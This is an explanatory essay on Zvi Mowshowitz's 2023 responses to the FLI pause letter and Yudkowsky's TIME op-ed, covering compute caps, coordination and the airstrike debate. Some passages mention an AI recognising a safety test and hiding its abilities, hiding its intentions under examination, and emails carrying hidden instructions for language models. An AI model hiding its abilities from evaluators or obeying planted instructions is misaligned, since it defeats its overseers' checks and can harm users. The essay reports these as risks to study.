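# Zvi Mowshowitz on the AI Pause Letter and Yudkowsky's TIME Op-Ed, Spring 2023

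## The two calls to stop and the newsletter that answered them

Zvi Mowshowitz writes *Don't Worry About the Vase*, a newsletter that has been mostly about artificial intelligence since early 2023. That spring he answered two public appeals to stop building larger AI systems. "Pause Giant AI Experiments", usually called the pause letter, came from the non-profit Future of Life Institute (FLI). It asked AI laboratories to go at least six months without training anything more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March. The other appeal was an op-ed in TIME magazine by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had worked on the dangers of AI since 2001. Yudkowsky thought six months was far too little and called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs.

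### The newsletter

The index entry *Zvi Mowshowitz* quotes the blog Astral Codex Ten introducing him as a former trader and professional player of the card game Magic. In *The Best of Don't Worry About the Vase*, he calls himself a Rationalist but not an Effective Altruist. Rationalists are a loose community that grew up around Yudkowsky's online essays on how to think well. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and many of them work on AI risk. Mowshowitz recommends Yudkowsky's essays in the same piece, so he came to the TIME op-ed as an admirer of its author, though he did not agree with all of it.

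At the end of March 2023, Mowshowitz wrote in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* that he had started writing about AI "less than two months ago". By then he was publishing a numbered weekly issue as well as longer posts. *AI #5* had 31 short sections, of which 22 dealt mostly with what AI systems could now do and seven mostly with safety and the risk of extinction. The other two were a table of contents and some jokes.

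Throughout his writing that spring, Mowshowitz distinguished between two kinds of worry about AI. He used "safety", in scare quotes, for worries such as polluted information and lost jobs. He called concern about existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future, "AI NotKillEveryoneism". The label is ugly, but it is hard to mistake for concern about chatbots spreading falsehoods. He took both worries seriously and thought they needed very different responses.

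### Training runs and the GPT-4 line

A language model such as GPT-4 starts as an enormous set of random numbers. During a training run, computers feed the model text, compare its guess at the next word with the real one, and adjust the numbers slightly to improve its next guess. They repeat this an immense number of times, on thousands of specialised chips (GPUs) running for weeks or months. The total amount of calculation is called the run's compute. The company then tunes the trained model with feedback from human raters before selling access to it.

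Both appeals sought to limit training runs rather than later stages of development. This made sense to Mowshowitz because training a large model is slow and expensive and takes controlled equipment, expertise and good data, whereas a small group can connect an existing model to other software more or less at will. Training is therefore a choke point, a stage so few actors can reach that someone could enforce a limit there. By his count, at most four organisations could train a model more powerful than GPT-4 in the following six months.

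GPT-4 was the strongest model on the market, so a limit set just above it affected only the next generation and left every existing product alone. GPT-4 had also surprised people who thought they knew what to expect, including the economist Bryan Caplan, who had bet that no AI would earn A grades on five of his last six exams before January 2029. ChatGPT, the earlier OpenAI system, got a D on one. Mowshowitz reported in his fifth issue that GPT-4 got an A about three months after Caplan made the bet. After looking at the exam, Mowshowitz was less impressed by the jump than Caplan was, because 20 of the 100 points went to summarising what two well-known economists had said, and he suspected that questions much like most of the others were somewhere in the training text. He thought Caplan should have been surprised earlier, when a machine could pass at all.

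The letter was less clear about what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant in practice, and it gave no number. Two days after the op-ed, the Future of Life Institute answered critics in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which said that most researchers treat a training run's compute as a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. This is workable in principle, but OpenAI had kept GPT-4's compute secret, so outsiders could only have estimated where the threshold should lie.

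### What the pause letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is about a page and a half long. It opens with the charge that AI labs are in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their makers can understand, predict or reliably control. Four questions follow: whether we should let machines fill our information channels with propaganda; automate all jobs, even the fulfilling ones; develop nonhuman minds that might in time outnumber and replace us; and "risk loss of control of our civilization." The first two belong with Mowshowitz's everyday harms, and the last two are existential. The institute drew one conclusion from all four, that "unelected tech leaders" must not make such decisions.

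To support its call, FLI cited OpenAI's own statement that a time might come for independent review before the training of future systems, and for the most advanced efforts to limit how fast their compute grew. FLI agreed and added, "That point is now."

FLI mainly asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, immediately and for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, outside experts would audit compliance, and any system that followed the protocols would have to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The footnote to that phrase cites the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, under which AI systems should pose no "unreasonable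 safety risk". This is a noticeably lower standard than "beyond a reasonable doubt", which is the standard used in criminal courts. The letter also includes a third test, that developers should build powerful AI only once they are confident that its effects will be positive and its risks manageable.

Alongside the pause, FLI wanted developers and policymakers to speed up the building of a governance system, with at a minimum:

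- new regulators dedicated to AI
- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and of large stocks of computing power
- watermarking and similar methods, to tell real material from synthetic and to trace leaked models
- auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for technical safety research
- institutions able to cope with the economic and political disruption, especially to democracy

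FLI listed four precedents for holding back a technology: human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research (experiments that make pathogens more dangerous) and eugenics.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote in the letter that it was not asking for a pause on AI development in general, and repeated in its FAQ that the pause would not affect ordinary research or systems already on sale. Only frontier training runs by the largest developers would stop. FLI staff also conceded that the governance work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". They hoped that competing companies would use the time to coordinate, and that the pause would help build political will for the rest of that work.

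### Who signed, and who did not

FLI's founders include the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn (Fortune, 2023). FLI's staff wrote the letter after consulting experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the most prominent academics in AI, and the heads of several AI-focused NGOs. Everyone else first saw it when FLI asked them to sign.

Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were the signers who made the headlines, but Mowshowitz also picked out the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the AI critic Gary Marcus, and Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at Google's lab DeepMind whom he said he respected a lot. Some signers did not fully agree with the letter. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky also works, signed because he saw it as a step in the right direction, but told people he preferred Yudkowsky's proposal.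 Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, disagreed with parts of the letter but signed it as a reality check.

The launch went badly. The letter is dated 22 March, but the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had it under embargo, and somebody shared it on social media before the institute was ready. Pranksters, or people with worse motives, then added the names of people who had never signed. In the LessWrong thread *FLI open letter*, a commenter who had helped run an earlier online petition pointed out how easily false names could be entered and advised FLI to check signatures by email. FLI paused the list to deal with the problem, and Mowshowitz described a backlog of names waiting to be processed. By 31 March, FLI was vouching for the names at the top of the list, but this assurance did not cover the whole list.

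The early totals therefore deserve some caution. Fortune counted over 1,100 signatures on 29 March. Two days later FLI reported more than 1,800 signatures from chief executives alone and more than 1,500 from professors. Its page now shows 31,810 signatures. The best-known academic signature is not in doubt, because Mila, Bengio's own institute, confirmed in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) that he co-signed on 29 March.

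### What Yudkowsky asked for instead

Yudkowsky is a decision theorist who leads research at MIRI, and many people regard him as a founder of AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what their makers intend. TIME's author page for him lists his op-ed under the headline "The Open Letter on AI Doesn't Go Far Enough". He began by conceding that a six-month moratorium would be better than none, and said he respected the people who had signed the letter. He had not signed it himself because he thought FLI understated the danger and asked for too little.

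FLI had written about AI that competes with humans, but Yudkowsky cared about what happens once AI is smarter than humans, and he thought a lab might cross that threshold without noticing. He argued that somebody could in principle build an AI that cares about people, but that nobody currently knows how. A powerful AI without that care could kill people without hating them, because they are made of atoms it will have other uses for. It would not stay inside computers for long, since laboratories already make proteins to order from emailed DNA sequences. Humanity would lose to it, much as a ten-year-old loses at chess to Stockfish 15, one of the strongest chess programs. Yudkowsky expected that if anyone built a superhumanly smart AI under anything like present conditions, "literally everyone on Earth will die". He presented this as the obvious result and explicitly rejected the idea that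 it was a remote possibility.

The objection to six months comes out of simple arithmetic. AI had taken more than sixty years to get from first proposals to its present abilities. Making superhuman AI safe, in the minimal sense that it does not kill everyone, could in his view take at least half as long, which means thirty years or more. Engineers normally learn from failures along the way, but here the first serious failure would leave nobody to learn from it. Yudkowsky saw no plan at the labs either. OpenAI intended to have a future AI work out alignment for it, and DeepMind, he wrote, had no plan at all. (He added a separate worry, that nobody could tell whether a future GPT-5 was conscious and so had rights.)

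He asked for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, including those by governments and militaries. He considered one exemption, for systems trained only on biology problems and never on text from the internet, but said he would drop it at once if it complicated matters. Governments would shut down the large GPU clusters, track every GPU sold, and cap the compute anyone could use to train a model. The cap would have to fall over the years, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of calculations. International agreements would stop the work from moving abroad.

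Two sentences about enforcement drew most of the attention. In the first, Yudkowsky wrote that if intelligence agencies find a country outside the agreement building a GPU cluster, governments should fear "a shooting conflict between nations" less than a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". In the second, he asked diplomats to make explicit that preventing extinction by AI is "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange", and that allied nuclear powers are "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" if reducing the risk of large training runs requires it. Readers immediately argued over whether this was a call for violence.

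### The order of events

All of this happened within a few weeks, and Mowshowitz was writing while it did.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 22 March | Official date of the pause letter |
| 23 March | OpenAI announces plug-ins, which connect GPT-4 to outside software |
| 27 March | The economist Tyler Cowen publishes an essay in favour of pressing ahead; Mowshowitz replies within days |
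| 29 March | The letter is in wide circulation; TIME publishes Yudkowsky's op-ed |
| 30 March | Mowshowitz posts his response to the letter and, later that day, AI #5 |
| 31 March | FLI publishes its FAQ |
| 5 April | Mowshowitz posts his response to the op-ed |
| 6 April | AI #6 |
| 12 April | FLI publishes its policy recommendations, *Policymaking in the Pause* |
| 13 April | AI #7 |
| 20 April | AI #8 |

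The dates of Mowshowitz's posts are partly inferred from issue numbers. He lists AI #165 under 23 April 2026 in *Don't Worry About the Vase*, and an unbroken weekly series puts AI #5 160 weeks earlier, on Thursday 30 March 2023. This date fits the other evidence. He mentions both the letter and the op-ed in AI #5, and in *AI #6* he places them in the previous week and says that his post on the op-ed went out "yesterday".

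In his essay, which came out before the letter, Cowen argued that nobody can foresee where so large a change leads, that disruption is coming anyway, and that China will not wait. Mowshowitz had therefore already worked through one case against slowing down when FLI's appeal arrived. Cowen promptly became what Mowshowitz called the "de facto opposition leader" against it.

Mowshowitz wrote about the letter first and put off the op-ed, which he thought needed more time. He wrote quickly because "good thoughts now seem better than great thoughts next week". His verdict on the letter was favourable on balance, but it was a first reaction that he expected to revise. Three weeks later he opened *AI #8* with the news that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and that China had drafted strict rules for language models. He read both as "something not entirely unlike a pause".

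## Mowshowitz's case for a six-month pause and the objections to it

Mowshowitz backed the pause letter but expected the pause itself to do very little. Six months without large training runs would have delayed GPT-5, if OpenAI had begun it, and perhaps similar systems at Google and Anthropic. The labs could still have collected data, tuned their existing models, built plug-ins around them and used the idle chips for GPT-4. After the pause, they would have trained a GPT-5 nearly six months better than the one they had postponed. He did not think the next model was likely to be an existential threat anyway, though he would not put the chance at zero. He concluded that critics who predicted terrible damage to progress were wrong about the proposal or the industry, or were lying, unless he was wrong himself.

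### Practice in coordination

Mowshowitz wanted a pause as practice, because he expected that labs might one day need to stop together. He thought that "the biggest barrier to coordination is often having no faith in others", and that a small agreement requiring little sacrifice would show that labs could coordinate. He was following Jess Riedel, who had pointed to the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists worked out safety rules for recombinant DNA while the field was still young.

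This argument has a gap. Mowshowitz thought the pause was unlikely, and if the main obstacle is that labs don't trust each other to stop, a public appeal that they all ignore could make things worse. He saw some good in the appeal even if it failed, because people who had long favoured slowing down were finally saying so in public.

Mowshowitz thought the practice had to focus on training because he saw no other workable choke point. He had almost no hope of controlling a model already in circulation, such as Meta's Llama, whose files had leaked. In his next weekly issue, he accepted that for everyday harms it is better to regulate how people use AI than to regulate the technology. But he worried about an AI powerful enough to break the rules on its use, since by then nobody could enforce them.

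The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an outside group, had tested GPT-4 for signs of an existential threat, and he also saw this test as a rehearsal. It came too early, because OpenAI then released a substantially more capable version than the one ARC had tested and added plug-ins nine days later. The test was also too small, because the testers made only some effort to turn GPT-4 into an agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps independently, and the public would try much harder within a week. Testing at that stage was also too late, because a model dangerous enough to fail might already have been dangerous during training, and might have recognised the test and hidden its abilities.

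Two weeks later he described what a better test would need. The testers would need a system with plug-ins that was at least as capable as the one the lab planned to release, the lab would need to say beforehand which results would stop the release, and there would need to be checks during the training run as well. He thought that even a test much better than ARC's would cost a tiny fraction of what training costs. This is the most practical part of his case, and it doesn't depend on anyone agreeing to a pause.

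### What he disliked in the letter

Mowshowitz wished FLI had kept jobs and propaganda apart from existential risk. He was very confident that FLI had combined them on purpose, since a pause in training was the only available way to prepare for both. The economist Adam Ozimek attacked the letter as a way to protect jobs, and Mowshowitz agreed that it would be "quite a terrible proposal" for that purpose.

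His biggest worry was the burden of proof. FLI wanted developers to build powerful AI only once they were confident that its effects would be positive. He thought this came close to an unacknowledged ban, because no technology with wide social effects could meet that standard in advance. He would instead have asked developers to be certain that a new system "can be contained and does not pose an existential risk to humanity", and to publish risk assessments before deployment. If he had wanted a ban, he would have written that such systems "should not be developed."

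His wording is narrower than FLI's because it leaves out jobs and other social effects, but it is also stricter because it requires certainty rather than confidence. Nobody knew how to settle the question, so his version, taken literally, may be even closer to a ban. He probably didn't mean it literally, because elsewhere in the post he was content with "acceptably little" existential risk and said he was not asking for mathematical proof.

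### Lost lead and hardware overhang

Matthew Barnett, who had taken the other side of Caplan's exam bet, made the most careful case against the pause in a series of Twitter posts. He argued that AI improves because companies train bigger models and find better algorithms, and that the pause would stop only the training of bigger models. Better algorithms would accumulate in the meantime, and when the pause ended the labs could use them all at once in much larger runs. Barnett called this a hardware overhang and thought it dangerous, because researchers can test safety methods much more easily on slightly stronger models than on one that is suddenly far stronger. A war might also lead a government to lift a long ban suddenly.

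His second argument was that a pause would let rivals catch up with OpenAI and so push it to cut corners later. A lab that is well ahead, he reasoned, can slow down when its systems become dangerous without losing its lead. He also suggested that the world might tolerate only so much delay, in which case it should save the delay for when AI is closer to being dangerous.

Mowshowitz answered that nobody would reliably know when AI was one step from danger, that OpenAI might not be ahead in the ways that matter, and that a lead that six months could destroy wasn't worth much. He accepted the overhang as a real problem only for long pauses, and some arithmetic supports him. If the largest training run a lab can afford grows fourfold every year, the first new run after a six-month pause would be about twice as large as the last one allowed, and after a three-year pause it would be 64 times as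 large.

So the reply works for the pause that FLI asked for. It works less well for Mowshowitz's own reasons for wanting one, because he valued the six months as groundwork for stronger limits, and those limits would create a large overhang. He admitted that he had no easy answer to this, and said that the alternative was still a race at full speed. Barnett later clarified that he had meant a fixed budget of delay only as a possibility. He added that delaying now might make it easier to delay later, which is close to what Mowshowitz had been saying.

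### Cowen's case for going ahead

Tyler Cowen made a broader objection in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), on his blog Marginal Revolution. He argued that most living Americans have known only American dominance and a lack of radical technological change, and that AI is about to bring such change. Nobody at the start of printing foresaw the scientific revolution or the wars of religion, but we would still choose to have the printing press. Cowen therefore recommended "radical agnosticism", treating every specific future, including extinction, as a distant possibility. He also thought that arguing at length about the future makes people too pessimistic, because destruction is easier to describe than how a complicated society holds together.

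Cowen reasoned that if the old stability was ending anyway, it was better to have the kind of upheaval that brings more intelligence, which could help with other existential risks and prolong American leadership. He saw no prospect of international cooperation when governments could not make the UN work or stop the war in Ukraine. He did support alignment work and had funded some of it.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, said Cowen's argument committed the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy", which is to reason that because nobody knows what will happen, it will be fine. Cowen replied that this was a gross misrepresentation, and that Alexander had left out China, the claim that AI development was happening anyway, and Knightian uncertainty (uncertainty that nobody can put probabilities on). Cowen had a point, since his essay compares two unknown futures and does not say that either is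 safe.

Alexander answered that whether AI is dangerous and whether anyone can stop it are separate questions. China's refusal to stop burning coal would be a serious obstacle to dealing with climate change, but it wouldn't make warming harmless. Mowshowitz sympathised with Alexander, who seems right on this point. A commenter under *Response to Tyler Cowen’s Existential risk, AI*, Mowshowitz's reply to the essay, gave a good example: an engineer can show that a particular reactor design might melt down without knowing the long-term effects of nuclear power. Agnosticism about the long term is a weak answer to such an argument, though the argument doesn't address Cowen's doubts about cooperation.

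### China, Washington and temporary measures

In *The permanent pause?* (2023), Cowen responded to the letter by asking whether regulation ever works so well even in simpler fields, and how long all this was supposed to take. He also asked how well the signers expected Congress to handle basic foreign policy, the next debt ceiling crisis or permitting reform. He quoted an old Washington saying that "in politics there is nothing so permanent as the temporary". He doubted that labs could improve their safety testing if they stopped making progress on capabilities.

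A few days later Cowen (2023), in *By Pausing AI, We'd Only Be Hurting Ourselves*, argued that even announcing a voluntary pause would bring in regulators and Congress, and perhaps investigations. He thought politicians would polarise the issue and could extend the delay indefinitely. He also expected the pause to damage national security and drive talent from innovative American companies. In *The game theory of an AI pause* (2023), an extract from the same column, he asked what Israel or Japan would do if their main ally stopped, and whether the pause would hurt small companies and protect large ones.

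Mowshowitz's main reply was his count of the labs that a pause would affect. A week after the letter, he had lowered it from at most four to at most three: Google, Anthropic, and OpenAI with Microsoft. The low count answers several objections, since a small company looking for a cancer cure could carry on, and Russia and North Korea could not break a pause on something they were unable to do. Mowshowitz complained that no opponent he had read would confirm or dispute the count.

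He also accused Cowen of assuming that labs can never cooperate. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both cooperated. But three labs that deal with each other year after year can punish cheating, and may gain more from a joint pause than from a race, so cooperation is possible, though not guaranteed.

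Mowshowitz was less convincing on politics. He faulted Cowen for treating the pause as a government programme and wrote that "No one is suggesting this first step would be enforced politically." But the letter did suggest this, because FLI's fallback was a government moratorium. Cowen's column was also about what politicians would do after a voluntary pause, so saying that the pause would be voluntary doesn't answer him. Mowshowitz had already conceded that effective government enforcement might require "extreme dystopian nightmares" and that he didn't know how to avoid them.

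He also dismissed too quickly the complaint that such an agreement would be illegal. He was right that companies are not required to pursue their core business when the risk is too great. But agreements between competitors to limit what they produce can violate American antitrust law, which he did not discuss.

Still, temporary measures do sometimes end, despite Cowen's saying. Biologists paused some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 and resumed them after the Asilomar conference, although they had a much clearer idea of what they needed to make safe.

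### What "more powerful than GPT-4" means

In the thread announcing his essay *AI Safety* (2023), the writer Jon Stokes criticized the letter's central request, calling it "fundamentally nonsensical" to pause one kind of AI research and continue the rest. According to Mowshowitz, Stokes also objected in the essay that nobody had defined "more powerful than GPT-4", or even knew what made GPT-4 more powerful than the model before it.

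Mowshowitz replied that there was a good measure. A model's skill at predicting the next word improves smoothly with the compute used to train it, so a rule could require labs to stop at a certain score. Or it could cap some function of compute, data and model size. The well-known formulas look roughly like this:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the average prediction error, N is the number of adjustable values in the model, and D is the amount of training text. E is the error that would remain no matter how large the model and its training set became, and A, B, a and b are constants that researchers fit to past runs. Compute is roughly proportional to N times D.

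This answers the complaint about definitions. An inspector can estimate compute before a run begins, but a fixed compute cap would allow more capable models as algorithms improve. A cap on prediction error would account for better algorithms, but the labs would have to agree on a test text that none of them had trained on.

Neither cap addresses Stokes's other objection, that the rest of AI research would keep making systems more capable. Mowshowitz agreed that it would, but said a partial limit was still a vast improvement. However, he had also written that if GPT-4 was dangerous at all, the danger would come from plug-ins, which the pause would not have restricted.

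### When would it end, and who would listen next time?

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist spending the year at OpenAI to work on the theory of AI safety, did not find extreme caution absurd. He thought that one major human tragedy caused by a generative model might be enough to make him support a pause. But in *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, he first had four questions for the signers. Would their reasoning have stopped the printing press? Why six months, and not six weeks or six years? How would anyone know when it was safe to resume? And how could people who had mocked GPT as unimpressive now call it dangerous?

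Mowshowitz could easily answer the first and last questions, because he worried about extinction and was impressed by GPT-4. On the length of the pause, he said that six weeks would accomplish nothing and nobody would agree to six years. Aaronson had a less flattering explanation from a friend, who signed because each new model made his safety papers obsolete. By this explanation, six months is about long enough to get a paper into a conference. Mowshowitz thought this far too cynical, but his own answer is about what people might accept and gives no reason to think that the necessary work fits into six months.

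The question about resuming is harder for supporters of a six-month pause. Mowshowitz wanted "highly robust checks" that AI was nowhere near a dangerous threshold, but he didn't say what that threshold was, and by his own account the ARC test was nothing like such a check. Barnett later pressed the same point in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, arguing that if the fear is that an AI will hide its intentions even under close examination, a lab may be unable to prove its system safe for decades, and a temporary pause would continue by default. Aaronson noted that Yudkowsky, by contrast, could answer all four questions consistently, whether or not one agreed with him.

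Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who took AI risk seriously, worried that calling for a pause so soon would make people less likely to heed later alarms. He preferred a massive government-backed effort on alignment, modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid vaccines into production. Mowshowitz supported such an effort with or without a pause, but feared that the money would go to easy problems or to work that made AI more capable.

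Mowshowitz's best reply to the objection that the letter cried wolf is Riedel's point that coordination has to start before it seems necessary. This would be persuasive if FLI had presented the pause as practice, but FLI told the public that the time to pause had come. Mowshowitz supported the letter while doubting that the next model was dangerous. If GPT-5 turned out harmless, a reader could reasonably trust the next warning less.

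### The harms already here

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, agreed with some of what FLI asked for but objected to how the letter described AI. Fortune's *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (2023) quotes her attack on its "unhinged A.I. hype, helping those building this stuff sell it". On this view, warning that a product might end civilisation makes it sound impressive. Bender wanted policymakers to look at how people use the technology to "concentrate and wield power".

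In Marketplace's *Do we have an AI hype problem*, she also explained how machine-made "noninformation" could dilute a site where people answer each other's questions. Once reliable answers are harder to find, people may also stop trusting the sources that deserve it. This harm doesn't require superintelligence or a loss of control. She and her co-authors had warned about the rush to ever larger language models in their "Stochastic Parrots" paper, two years before the letter. In August, Bender (2023) argued in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* that good regulation needs research on real harms.

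Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argued that the letter ignored "the version of each problem that's already harming people". He worried about people relying too much on unreliable systems, exploited labour, centralised power, and security holes that attackers could use now. He also thought trying to contain AI was neither feasible nor useful, and called it "a remedy that's worse than the disease."

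Mowshowitz dismissed both of them briefly. Bender had said that we can control ChatGPT by not setting it up as an easily accessible source of bad information, and Mowshowitz asked what magical "us" would switch it off. That is a fair question, but it also applies to the pause he supported, which relied on companies choosing not to train models. A company can choose just as easily not to release a chatbot.

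Mowshowitz mocked Narayanan's list but agreed with part of it. In the same post, he suggested keeping language models away from unread emails, because an attacker could hide instructions in a message and steal someone's identity. He considered this a business risk that companies already had reason to manage. He also agreed that limits on training were a poor way to deal with everyday harms. He and Narayanan disagree about whether existential risk is real enough to need its own policy, and neither Mowshowitz's jokes nor Bender's charge of hype does much to settle that.

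### Objections that come as a package

A week after the letter, Mowshowitz noticed that its opponents tended to raise the same seven objections together: the labs would never agree to a pause, China would never agree, nobody could enforce it, it would last far beyond six months, it would do little for safety, it would create an overhang, and it would cripple America's lead. He thought each was reasonable to raise, but some were logically unrelated, and he suspected that people often chose them to fit a mood and left their real objection unstated. Opponents also tended to treat the pause as a halt to all progress, except when warning about an overhang.

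This is partly right, but a person can consistently say that a pause will never happen and that it would do harm if it did. Mowshowitz's sample was also skewed, because he found some of these critics through Cowen, who was promoting every opponent he could find. Barnett's objections mostly follow from his view of how AI progresses. Jessica Taylor declined to sign mainly because she thought language models were a distraction that made human-level AI less likely, so she saw no reason to slow their development.

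Supporters of the pause also combined separate claims. FLI put propaganda, jobs and human extinction into one letter, although GPT-4 could already write propaganda and a pause on more powerful models would not have stopped it. Mowshowitz held that the pause would have little downside, leave OpenAI's lead intact, create no serious overhang and build trust between labs. These claims are largely independent, yet all of them favour the pause. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) treats the details of the dispute as less important than the "identity-based conflict" it revealed between people worried about present harms and people worried about future ones. Mowshowitz did say that anyone who thought human-level AI was almost certainly far off, or that language models were not bringing it closer, probably shouldn't support the letter.

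## Yudkowsky's shutdown proposal and how far Mowshowitz agreed

Mowshowitz posted his answer to the op-ed six days after his answer to the letter, and most of it was conditional. He wrote that for anyone who shared Yudkowsky's beliefs about AI, an enforced worldwide ban was "the only known sane proposal there is to be made". His own beliefs differed a little. He strongly supported worldwide limits on the size of training runs, but he would sacrifice less to get them than Yudkowsky would.

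### Where the two men differ

Mowshowitz accepted most of Yudkowsky's argument that present methods lead to extinction and that governments therefore have to stop large training runs everywhere. He saw a substantial probability of human extinction and thought most of Yudkowsky's individual arguments about the physical world were correct. He expected humanity would probably not survive long after someone built a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, even if people first solved some seemingly impossible problems. He hoped mostly that such systems are harder to build than people think and will not come soon.

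The case for Yudkowsky's plan seems to depend as much on how well the ban would work as on how likely doom is. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, in the thread *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), thought the plan made sense if the chance of doom was above 99% but was "absolutely insane" if it was below 20%. Suppose the chance of extinction is 20% and a treaty would halve it. With eight billion people alive, that saves 800 million lives on average. A nuclear war that killed five billion people would cancel this gain only if the treaty made such a war 16 percentage points more likely. But if secret projects carried on and the treaty lowered the chance of extinction by just one point, 1.6 points of extra nuclear risk would cancel the gain. This calculation ignores everyone whom better AI might have saved.

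Mowshowitz also said that someone less certain than Yudkowsky could reasonably want these drastic steps. He mainly disagreed with Yudkowsky's view that a ban was the only path with any real chance of survival. The later advanced AI arrives, the more time there would be to find another path. However, Mowshowitz did not say in the post what the other paths were, so the most important part of his disagreement has little support.

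Mowshowitz was more hopeful than Yudkowsky that governments could agree to a treaty, though he thought it less necessary. He thought they could enforce one with little likelihood of bombing anything and without a "dystopian nightmare". A week earlier he had feared exactly that and had not known how to avoid it, and he did not explain what had changed. Yudkowsky thought there was almost no hope of governments adopting his proposal, but he backed it because he saw no alternative. In a later exchange under the LessWrong copy of the op-ed, he said he was still no great optimist about policy, but "There is just nothing else left."

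Mowshowitz wrote that many people shouldn't support Yudkowsky's proposal as stated, because they don't expect human-level AI soon or don't see how a ban would help.

### Whether China would agree

Mowshowitz was more optimistic about China than most people he talked to. He argued that a deal would serve the interests of both China and its Communist Party. If America was willing to "take one for Team Humanity", he saw no reason to assume China would cheat.

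A commenter writing as a Chinese reader disagreed, saying that Chinese intellectuals did not consider AI safety a real issue and that no Chinese researcher had said AI would kill everyone by default. Because America had restricted the sale of advanced chips to China, the commenter argued, Beijing would see any treaty as an attempt to keep China behind and would accept only terms that let it reach transformative AI first. The commenter also compared Western fears of AI to Christian belief in the rapture. Someone replied that nobody in the United States had cared three years earlier either, and that people in China could work out the danger as people in the West had.

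That is a fair reply to the claim about Chinese opinion, since opinion can change, but the point about chips is harder to answer. A ban is in China's interest only if its leaders think the technology is more dangerous than useful and trust the United States to give it up too. Yudkowsky wrote in the op-ed that China would need to see that the United States was not seeking an advantage. Neither he nor Mowshowitz explained how the United States could show this while limiting China's access to chips.

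### Was it a call for violence?

In *Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)*, Mike Solana, who runs the technology newsletter Pirate Wires, made the strongest case that Yudkowsky had moved the debate "in the direction of violence". Solana agreed that building something nobody can understand was dangerous and stupid, and he wanted the labs to be more open. But he pointed out that the AI apocalypse was speculation, whereas Yudkowsky had proposed the airstrikes as policy.

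Solana also noted that brilliant people had predicted the end of the world before. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Arthur Compton argued that even a minuscule risk of this was reason to stop. The work continued, and now we have nuclear power. Solana wanted real evidence of an impending apocalypse before anyone considered bombing a nuclear superpower. This demand is reasonable, but Teller's case doesn't support it much, because the physicists calculated that ignition was practically impossible before they tested a bomb, and nobody has a comparable calculation for superintelligence.

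Solana was less worried about Yudkowsky than about his readers. He compared people who predict AI doom to people who call abortion murder. He had only ever believed that the ones who planted bombs at clinics were sincere, because anyone who really thought there was a baby-killing factory down the street would do something about it. Yudkowsky mostly went on podcasts, so Solana did not expect him to attack anyone. But Solana thought other people were looking for a reason to do something crazy, and he ended with the warning "You're going to get someone killed."

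Mowshowitz complained that Solana contradicted himself by saying both that the worriers didn't believe their own words and that those words would lead to murder. But the two claims are about different people, and an unstable reader may act on a claim that its author only half believes. Solana's abortion comparison is weaker, because somebody can believe that AI will kill everyone and also see that killing an engineer would not prevent it.

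Mowshowitz urged his readers not to commit violence over AI or try to get any other private citizen to do so, and he was highly confident that Yudkowsky agreed. In February, before the op-ed, Yudkowsky had explained that by "violence" he meant individuals initiating force, and that he would support police or even military action against laboratories working on superpathogens. Mowshowitz thought most people used the word this way. He argued that every law ultimately depends on somebody with a gun, yet nobody says that wanting a new law is calling for violence. He also argued that explicit threats are meant to deter. Police are willing to shoot bank robbers so that people don't rob banks, and an alliance would threaten to bomb a data center so that nobody builds it.

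Yudkowsky defended himself in much the same way. In a note he added to the TIME piece on 30 March, he wrote that George Orwell and Robert Heinlein had taught him to admit that politics rests on force. He welcomed critics to argue that his treaty was not worth the force it would require, and said he had been frank about that force to help them do so.

A German reader on LessWrong rejected the distinction, because a person shot by the police is just as dead as one shot by anybody else. The reader still respected Yudkowsky for speaking plainly, and thought that anyone who wants a treaty to work has to support violent enforcement if diplomacy fails. The objection has some merit, but it is mainly about vocabulary, since Mowshowitz never said that state force was harmless.

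### Countries outside the agreement

The comparison with law enforcement works for a country that signs the treaty and then cheats, but Yudkowsky wrote about a country outside the agreement, which would have broken no promise. David Mathers made this objection in the Effective Altruism Forum thread, writing that such an attack "is not a treaty enforcement mechanism".

Others in the same thread replied that a country that openly made biological weapons might face military action whether or not it had signed the convention against them. They also expected diplomacy and sanctions to come before any airstrike. One reader cited Israel's airstrikes on an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a suspected nuclear site in Syria in 2007, neither of which led to war. Another pointed out that in both cases a nuclear power attacked a country without nuclear weapons.

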